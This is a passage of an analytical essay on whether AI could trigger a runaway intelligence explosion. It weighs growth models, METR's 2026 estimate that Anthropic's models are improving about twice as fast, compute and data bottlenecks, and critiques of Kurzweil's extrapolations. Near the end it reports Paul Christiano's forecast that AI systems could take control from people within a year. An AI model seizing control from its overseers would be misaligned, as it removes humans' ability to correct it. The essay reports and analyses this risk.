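Even if r is above 1, the size of the speedup depends on how far above. At 1.07, each doubling of research takes about 5% less time than the one before. For AI progress to become a million times as fast, total research would have to double 285 times, growing by a factor of about 10^86, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If r were 2, it would have to double only 20 times. Both values count as an explosion in theory, but only r = 2 could plausibly produce a millionfold speedup before something stopped it.

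Better AI would also have to keep up with the growing difficulty of technology in general. Under the first table's assumptions, keeping the multiplier at a million would require research effort to rise 34-fold every hour, on top of the original millionfold jump. By the end of the first day, AI would be doing the work of about 7 × 10^49 human researchers, or one for every two atoms in the Earth.

### Do small gains have large effects?

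In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers was more optimistic about diminishing returns. He suggested that a 10% improvement in the ability to design AI might well lead to a next generation that is more than 10% better. Small differences between people can have very large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly more able than an average person on any absolute scale but helped create the computer.

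Turing was exceptional, but he also worked when the theory of computation was almost untouched. Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result by another route in the same year, 1936. A person with Turing's talent who entered the field today would find that others had already made its most accessible discoveries. The example shows that talent can matter enormously in a new field, but not that the returns to talent stay high as the field matures.

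Gwern addresses a related argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The writer Ramez Naam supposed that a mind twice as intelligent might be four times as hard to design. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. He also objects that Naam keeps the AI's resources fixed, when it could use more computers or take more time.

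Gwern accepts that returns diminish, but thinks they always have and that it hasn't mattered much. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse without being eleven times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, yet humans took over the planet and went to the Moon. Small advantages can also add up. By Gwern's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have beaten Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

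This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks diminishing returns would make AI harmless or unimportant, but it gives much less support to the prediction of a millionfold speedup. Chess is a contest, and in a contest a slightly better player can win almost everything. A sprinter who wins every race by a hundredth of a second gets all the medals but isn't noticeably faster than the others. Similarly, an AI company with a small lead might dominate its industry while technology as a whole advanced only a little faster.

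### How much progress is left to make

Every calculation so far has assumed that there is always more to discover, however hard it is to find, and that may be false. The table shows what different amounts of progress would mean if a year of progress is 1% growth in productivity.

| Years of progress | Productivity multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 334 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | about 10^43 |
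| 1,000,000 | about 10^4,321 |

Nothing in physics obviously rules out an economy 28 times as productive as ours, but a factor of 10^43 is far less plausible. If the population stayed the same, the average person would earn in one second more than 10^25 times what the whole world now produces in a year. A million years of progress would multiply productivity by the number mentioned earlier, which has more than 4,300 digits, and that much progress may not be possible.

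Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a similar calculation in *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people couldn't travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

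Some readers replied that creativity could keep improving life without using more material, an objection Karnofsky discusses in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Productivity measures the value of what people make, and a better song doesn't need more atoms, so creativity could raise the limit a lot. But it is hard to see how songs or anything else could become 10^70 times as valuable to people who still have human brains and 24 hours in a day.

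Karnofsky thinks present growth rates are so unusual that we should expect something else eventually, possibly an explosion. An economy could double every year for about 250 years before it reached the same limit, or every month for about twenty. A steady millionfold speedup of 1% growth would reach it in about six days. The limit therefore allows at least a few hours of progress at the "centuries in hours" rate, but it is a much more serious problem for anyone who expects millions of years of progress.

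Particular technologies would reach their limits sooner. The silicon in a large chip weighs a gram or two and contains about 3 × 10^22 atoms. Today's most advanced chips have around 10^11 transistors, so even if a single atom could serve as a transistor, there would be room for fewer than forty more doublings, or under eighty years of progress at the usual pace. In the earlier calculation for chips, a million times the research effort produced 164 years of progress in the first year. The same effort would reach the limit of one transistor per atom in just under a day.

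AI itself may also have limits, and Ord lists several that could stop an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Intelligence may depend on resources, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chips and neural networks might still fall well short of what physics allows. There may be no training data for some skills, particularly those that people can't put into words. A defect in the AI that started the explosion could also end it before it reached any of these limits.

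Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well before AI was as intelligent as anything can be, though writers often assume it would continue to that point. Gwern points out that improvement doesn't have to go on forever to be important, since AI that stopped improving anywhere above the human level would still be more capable than people. Both can be right, and neither has a way to estimate where improvement would stop.

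Ord also argues that progress is limited by what he calls the generation time, the length of each round of AI improvement. AI improves in rounds because somebody has to build and train a system before it can help with the next one. In his analysis, no amount of improvement per round can produce infinite growth in a finite time unless the generation time also shrinks towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. A new way of making chips can take decades, and a better training method can take months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that alone would probably not keep improving the model for long.

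If rounds stop getting shorter and each one brings the same percentage improvement, AI progress settles into a faster exponential and no longer accelerates. Suppose a new generation of AI now takes six months. If rounds eventually fell to one week and each brought the same percentage improvement as now, progress would be 26 times as fast. For a millionfold speedup, a round would have to take 16 seconds. Larger improvements in each round would allow longer rounds, but AI would also reach its ceiling in fewer of them.

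### The difficulty of particular technologies

We can't tell from a growth equation whether molecular nanotechnology is fifty years of progress away or five thousand. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, accepts that AI could plausibly improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But it says many people then assume that AI could invent near-light-speed spacecraft or nanotechnology within a year or two, though hardly anyone has tried to work out how difficult these inventions are.

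Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology and define it exactly, for example a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onward. They would then make explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control, and estimate how long those systems would take to build the probe or what resources they would need. They could change the assumptions to find out whether thinking a hundred times as fast saves ninety-nine years or only a few months.

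The obvious objection is that nobody can predict a superintelligence's methods. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, more intelligent systems could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still find a shortcut, but anyone who expected it to succeed within a few years would at least have to say which extra abilities would make the difference.

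This kind of work has succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits it chose this and its other examples because they came true. The examples also show the method's limits, since Tsiolkovsky could calculate the speed a rocket needed but not how long engineers would take to build one. Drexler's designs for molecular machines have the same problem, because nobody has yet shown whether a billion AI engineers would need a year or a century to build the first one.

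## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Nobody can test the effect of a billion AI engineers, but people can measure how much today's AI systems help the companies that build them. If AI ever sets off a runaway speedup, it should appear first in AI research, because researchers can use a new model to help develop its successor as soon as it is trained, and most of their experiments need only computers. The best measurement so far suggests that one company, Anthropic, is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

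### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but was given free use of Anthropic's models.

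The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score, so that old models can be compared with new ones. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

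The result depends heavily on a few recent models. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The acceleration is much harder to see in the public models alone. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those could argue that Anthropic made one unusual jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

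METR's alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on a factor of around two, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

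A factor of two here is a progress multiplier, but only for capabilities on what METR describes as "well-specified tasks". The size of an index point is also arbitrary. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five more points on its index roughly double a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. If the rule held for Anthropic's version, gaining points twice as fast would mean doubling the time horizon twice as often. Measuring progress in hours of work rather than doublings would give a different multiplier for the same models.

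METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

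### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company can speed up for many reasons, and METR guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the change. Much of AI companies' past progress came from using more chips, but METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause this time. It would have expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration difficult unless some other input had grown remarkably, and AI's contribution to the research was an obvious candidate.

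But the acceleration began in late 2025, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role at that point. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities that seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. Those models gained a great deal from a new training method, so one good idea can suddenly speed up progress. The timing of Anthropic's speedup therefore can't show that AI caused it.

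In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a review in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, pointing to the small sample, the framing of the questions, and its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their productivity.

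Code output is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers were producing about eight times as much code per person as before they had coding agents, according to The Decoder. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The median answer in a March survey of 130 employees was a fourfold boost, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

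In July, METR (2026) published a calculation that turns the code figure into an estimate of "researcher uplift", the increase in how much a researcher gets done. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code output is now M times as large. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is

M^β

where β is the share of time once spent on code (and has nothing to do with the β that measures how fast ideas get harder to find). With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is 2.83. A more flexible model gives 2.75 to 2.91. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, the range falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with other work, and lower if the new code is wordier than the old.

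These figures are reasonably consistent. In the idea production function from the previous section, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.7 times as fast if λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is about one half. That speed-up is close to what METR's estimate implies for AI's contribution. An uplift of twelve would need a λ of only about 0.2 to produce the same speed-up. These calculations don't establish the cause, because λ could have other values and the slow growth of other inputs could also hold progress back, but they show how a company's workers might become much faster while its progress speeds up only moderately.

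Almost all of this help still involves people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly speeds them up as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

The speedup surprised several people who follow the field closely. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. These underestimates are a reason to take the possibility of further surprises seriously, though they don't show how large those would be.

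### Anthropic's own assessment

Before METR published, Anthropic wrote in its August public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

The two organisations hardly disagree on the numbers. METR's 1.9 covers the whole acceleration, whatever its cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributes about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double. METR's figure is also for October and includes models that didn't exist when Anthropic wrote its August report. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast as before without AI having doubled the pace by itself.

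They do disagree about how Anthropic described its evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's suggestion seems right, since nobody can measure this factor precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

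Beyond the choice of words, METR objected that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety rules. So a small numerical difference near a threshold can matter a lot for a company's safety obligations, even though it makes almost no difference to a forecast of a millionfold speedup.

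### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures of model performance, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and which conclusions this affected.

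Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His argument is reasonable, particularly if a faster race would be dangerous. But even if Anthropic's motives are good, readers can't inspect the evidence or run the unreleased models themselves.

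METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that METR invented its result, and its staff could have published a more comfortable one.

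Despite the redactions, outsiders can see how the estimate of 1.9 follows from the index and how much it changes with different methods. The guess of 80% is much harder to assess, because METR formed it from interviews and internal data that it mostly can't describe. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have ended the argument.

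### How strong the feedback is

Faster progress doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. AI could double the pace of research and then stop increasing it, if each later improvement helped less than the one before. Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on the returns parameter r.

In a September guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop has only 10–20% of the strength it needs, so it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. If each round of improvement makes possible another round one-fifth as large, the rounds add up to only 1.25 times the first, however long the process continues. If each is one-tenth as large as the last, they add up to 1.11 times the first. The total grows without limit only if each round makes possible another at least as large.

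Naam's estimate is far more pessimistic than Tadepalli's, whose central values for r were above 1. Naam calls his figure the best that current data allow, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He separates several things that people call recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. They range from making human researchers more productive, through systems that work alone but face diminishing returns, to a runaway loop. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

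Noahpinion summarises his reasons in a later post: AI still automates only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should bring a smaller speedup than the last, and further acceleration will require exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's data from unreleased models have since weakened that last reason, but the other three don't depend on it.

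For the first, Naam uses OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about fifteen minutes, and that task length was no longer in July than over the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on three-hour tasks.

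Research involves long chains of such tasks. If one failure ruined everything that followed, a model with an 86% success rate would get through ten tasks in a row only 22% of the time, and through an eight-hour day of 32 tasks less than 1% of the time. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation underestimates them, but it illustrates why people remain in charge. Anthropic's figures show the same division of labour. Its models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of its research tasks, but they did not complete the work entirely by themselves in any of the recorded cases.

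These records measure how independently AI works. A company can get much faster even with an assistant that needs frequent help, so Naam's evidence and METR's are compatible. Still, the flat line in OpenAI's data is some evidence against a smooth path to full automation within a year. Naam warns that the tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison between fifteen minutes and three hours is rough.

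The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at research spending. Noahpinion reports that they find AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more spending than the last. Their estimates from an economic model of self-improvement suggest that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

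Research can speed up even as each advance becomes more expensive. If a company's research budget triples while the price of each advance rises by half, it makes advances twice as fast. AI labour may have the same effect as a bigger budget for a while. That can continue only if AI lowers the cost of research faster than increasing difficulty raises it, and one year of data from Anthropic isn't enough to tell whether it does.

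### Computing power and data

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to share the available chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) investigated whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, from how the mix of the two changed with their relative price.

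Whitfill and Wu's first specification counts all research computing power equally and gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers and chips are good substitutes. Their second assumes that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the latest models. A laboratory with ten times the computing power can then run no more experiments than before if the latest models are also ten times as large. The estimated σ is then −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense here, but the estimate is statistically close to zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace computing power at all.

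The table shows how much that disagreement matters when research labour increases and computing power stays fixed. The two inputs start with equal weight, and the table includes a value of 0.5 for comparison.

| Research labour multiplied by | Total research input if σ = 2.58 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 320,000 | 2 | 1 |

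In the first case, a millionfold increase in labour alone achieves about a third of what a millionfold increase in both labour and computing power would, and in the last case it achieves nothing. Data from the same companies and years support both results, depending on how large an experiment has to be. The table shows research input, so even a 320,000-fold increase would speed up progress by much less than that if ideas kept getting harder to find.

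The need for large experiments probably varies with the kind of research. A small test may be enough to show the value of a better way of scheduling work on chips, but a training method that helps small models may fail on large ones, and finding out requires an expensive training run. AI could help by designing small experiments that reveal more, but we can't estimate how much from past data, which cover only four companies over a decade, none of which had automated researchers.

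METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, algorithms or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of these limits had changed several times as it learned more. It was confident that growth in training computing power had not accelerated, but this doesn't mean that growth had stopped. Anthropic's speedup did not test what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

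Data could become the next limit. A model can practise proofs or programming almost endlessly because a computer can check the answers. Naam expects superhuman performance in such fields, and says AI already has it in chess and Go. In other fields, somebody has to supply the examples or judge the results. Today's models need far more examples than people do, and struggle to learn reliably from experience as they work.

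AI research includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. A program can check in minutes whether new code runs faster, but a decision about which research direction to pursue may take months to prove right or wrong. A model that learned mainly from the first kind of task could become very good at engineering but remain mediocre at choosing projects. Epoch AI similarly cautions that tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much as the benchmarks suggest.

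### The case for much faster progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks such obstacles will soon matter much less. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026, he says, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In passages quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to this kind of mathematics. Both have many discoveries within reach that nobody has made yet, and both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields. Researchers can also check the results, so models can practise.

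Patel estimates that each automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human one, because today's AI works at about ten times human speed and doesn't need nights or weekends off. Ten times the speed for all 168 hours of the week, compared with a human's forty, gives a factor of 42, which is close to his estimate. He expects automated engineers to make up for a shortage of data by building tens of thousands of times as many training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) as companies have now.

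Mathematics is evidence that AI can go quickly from giving a field almost no useful help to producing superhuman results, so OpenAI's fifteen-minute tasks may not be a lasting limit. But a mathematician can check a proof without training a model, whereas many ideas in AI research need an expensive experiment. More practice tasks also help only if their scores reflect the skill a researcher needs, and people are much less sure how to score good judgement than how to score a program's speed.

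Patel's factor of fifty is for research effort per worker and doesn't account for how many chips the workers would have. With enough copies, total research effort could still increase greatly. If Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is right, much of that increase would speed up research, but if their second is right, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing time.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, forecast that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months, according to thezvi. He wants companies to pause until security and the means of controlling AI are much better.

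Christiano's warning applies even if the speedup is far less than a millionfold. If a company makes five years of progress in one year, its safety researchers may fall badly behind, and a system could become dangerous even if technology in general moves little faster than it does now. Someone who doubts the large numbers could therefore agree with him about the pause. His forecast also doesn't support the claim that centuries of progress will fit into hours.

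### From two to a million

A multiplier of two means that Anthropic improves its models as much in six months as it once did in a year. Going from one to two takes one doubling of speed, reaching ten takes a little over three, and reaching a million takes about twenty.

We can't tell from one observed doubling how long the other nineteen would take, or whether they would happen. If the multiplier doubled every year from two in October 2026, it would reach a million in 2045. If the next doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, it would reach a million within two years. If a shortage of chips limited AI's help, the multiplier might level off at three. METR's data fit all three curves, especially since the present multiplier could be anything from 1.3 to 3.

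A measured tenfold speedup would be much more informative, because it would show that AI could do most of the work that limits the pace of AI research. It would also make the larger multipliers in *AI 2027* easier to believe. But it would still cover only one company's models on tasks with clear answers. To speed up technology as a whole, those models would have to bring similar gains to fields where experiments are slower and progress takes more than better benchmark scores, such as building a factory or finishing a drug trial.

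The measurements are evidence against the view that AI can't help improve AI, or that its help is too small to notice. They also make a tenfold speedup in AI research more plausible than it was a year ago. At a millionfold speedup, though, Anthropic would have to make what used to be a year's progress every 32 seconds, but the three unreleased models behind METR's estimate took from July to October to finish training.

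## Whether numerical singularity forecasts are scientific

Even with real models to test, METR could only estimate that Anthropic's speedup was between 1.3 and 3 times. Singularity forecasters make numerical predictions about machines that nobody has built, sometimes a century ahead. Some scientists think such numbers are not scientific at all.

On 23 January 2022, the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* quoted Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, as saying that the next century would bring 20,000 years of AI progress at the current rate. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, replied soon afterwards in a blog post titled *Superintelligence* that the best AI researchers couldn't seriously make such predictions outside science fiction.

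His main reason was that research doesn't move at a steady pace. Physicists have failed for decades to unify the forces of nature, while AI advanced quickly after the deep learning breakthrough. He saw "no scientific basis" for predicting the pace of AI, and advised readers to be warier of a prediction the more exact it looked. Without giving numbers, he was confident that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves. But he thought it far from certain that the machines would be wildly more intelligent, because many computing problems get exponentially harder as they grow.

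Bengio's views on AI have since changed greatly, and he has become one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. He doesn't appear to have withdrawn his objection to the 20,000-year figure, and he doesn't need to, because a wide range of dates for one event is a much weaker claim than a total for a century of progress. But he did forecast the pace of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the broadest reading of his post.

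That reading goes too far in any case, because an irregular process can still have a probability. Faults in the Earth's crust stay quiet for decades and then slip in seconds, yet seismologists have estimated a 72% chance of a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. But seismologists have records of many earthquakes, and there is no record of a past singularity.

Bengio also thought that Gawdat's job at Google hardly qualified him to judge. But the figure should be judged by its derivation, and Gawdat didn't derive it.

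### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

The number goes back to *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The total follows if the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, and if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460

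Other figures in the book suggest that Kurzweil did count this way. He equates the twentieth century with about twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate, and the same method run backwards gives 19.98. He expects a century of progress in the first 25 years of the new century, which is exactly what the method gives (20 plus 40 plus half of 80). One figure doesn't fit, because he allows fourteen years for the first twenty years of progress and the method gives ten.

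Counting a whole decade at its closing rate exaggerates the total. If the rate rises smoothly and doubles every T years, the century brings

(T / ln 2) × (2^(100/T) − 1)

years of progress. With T at ten years, that is about 14,800. The correction is small next to the effect of changing T.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years of progress in the century |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | Fall in adoption time from the mobile phone to the web | 28,700 |
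| 10 years | Kurzweil's round figure | 14,800 |
| 20 years | Twice Kurzweil's figure | 890 |
| 44 years | Average fall in adoption time from radio to the web | 240 |
| No doubling | Steady progress | 100 |

Even with the generous closing-rate method, doubling every twenty years gives only 1,240.

The rows for 9 and 44 years both use Kurzweil's own data. In an endnote he measures the pace of change by how long a new communications technology took to reach a quarter of Americans. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the web seven. Between the mobile phone and the web, this time fell by 7.4% a year, a rate that halves it in nine years. From radio to the web it fell by an average of 1.6% a year, which halves it in about 44. Kurzweil prefers the recent rate because the decline has been getting steeper, as it has in his series. But that rate comes from only two products, and using it instead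 of the average makes the answer more than a hundred times larger.

Adoption times also measure how fast people start using inventions rather than how fast they create them. The web spread quickly partly because millions of Americans already owned a computer and a telephone line. Kurzweil also has to assume that halving the adoption time means doubling the rate of progress, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

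The unit has changed as people repeated the number. Kurzweil meant progress in technology generally at the 2000 rate, while Gawdat meant progress in AI at the rate of about 2022. In Kurzweil's model, any century brings 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first year, so people could announce the same figure every year without bringing it closer to a test. The Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk, *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), equates the change of the next 90 years with that of the last 10,000. By Kurzweil's method, the change of the last 10,000 years amounts to about twenty years at the 2000 rate, so the summary understates his claim by a factor of 500.

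Kurzweil also cites other evidence of acceleration, including a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. Much of the chart comes from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who combined thirteen lists, containing 203 important events in all, into 28 "canonical milestones". The gaps between them shrink towards the present. Kurzweil acknowledges in his notes that some dates are uncertain and that the method treats every event as equally important. Combining lists protects against one compiler's bias, but not against a bias they all share. The compilers all lived in the twentieth century, and people tend to remember recent events in finer detail.

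Modis himself doesn't accept Kurzweil's conclusion. He argues that growth like this follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. He also objects to Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no such point. If a quantity doubles every decade, the last thirty years of any hundred-year graph will look explosive. In 2021 Modis added that the exponential trend implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years as important as the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure, and that he could find none. Many people would now nominate modern AI, though that might still leave four missing. The measure is loose enough that people can disagree about whether AI counts.

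Kurzweil agrees that every single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he expects a newer one to take over each time, so that a "cascade of S-curves" keeps the overall trend exponential (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Computing has worked like that for a century, with vacuum tubes replacing relays and transistors replacing vacuum tubes. But a curve drawn through past technologies can't show whether a successor will always arrive on time.

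### Following a trend too far

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to all numerical forecasts of the singularity. His *Singular Simplicity* (2008) calls the extrapolation behind them "simple-minded". Even Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent huge sums to meet it. Medicine and brain science have no such plan, so he sees no reason to expect the same curve there.

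Nordmann's best example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute by thought, and by 2006 they could send forty, or about five letters a minute. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. He replied that they were ignoring the real limit, which was how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit.

Taken literally, the trend of a twentyfold rise every four years leads to an absurd 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, roughly two hundred times the speed of speech. The enthusiasts' actual forecast was much more modest and came fairly close. In 2023 two Californian teams reported that brain implants had let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the pace of ordinary conversation. The researchers got past Nordmann's limit by recording from inside the brain and using neural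 networks to decode the signals. Nordmann was right that the curve proved nothing, though his own argument was also weak because it relied on the limits of one method.

Nordmann also doubts that progress has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less change. The fall in child mortality shows that the changes that matter most to people needn't come from the fastest-growing technology. But he understates the progress in his own lifetime when he says deaths from stroke have continued "practically unabated". Adjusted for age, the American death rate from stroke fell by about three-quarters between 1969 and 2013.

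How progress looks depends on what people count. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, a blog post by the journalist John Horgan, mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who divided the number of innovations by the number of people and found that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Horgan thinks Huebner sounds as "kooky" as Kurzweil, but dividing by population is a reasonable way to test whether people are becoming more inventive, which is a different question from Kurzweil's.

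### The population curve of 1960

Others had extrapolated curves towards infinity before Kurzweil. According to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams began in 1904 with the growth of coal output and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, made a similar extrapolation of the world's population, with much better statistics. Their article in *Science*, which contains the model behind Thorstad's example of failed extrapolation, predicted doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026.

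They reasoned that people differ from fruit flies in a jar because people cooperate. A bigger population can build better technology and so grow faster still. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. On this curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit before the end of 2026. The day before doomsday, there would be about 62 trillion people, each with about two square metres of land. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that posterity would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

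| Mid-year | Population on the curve | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
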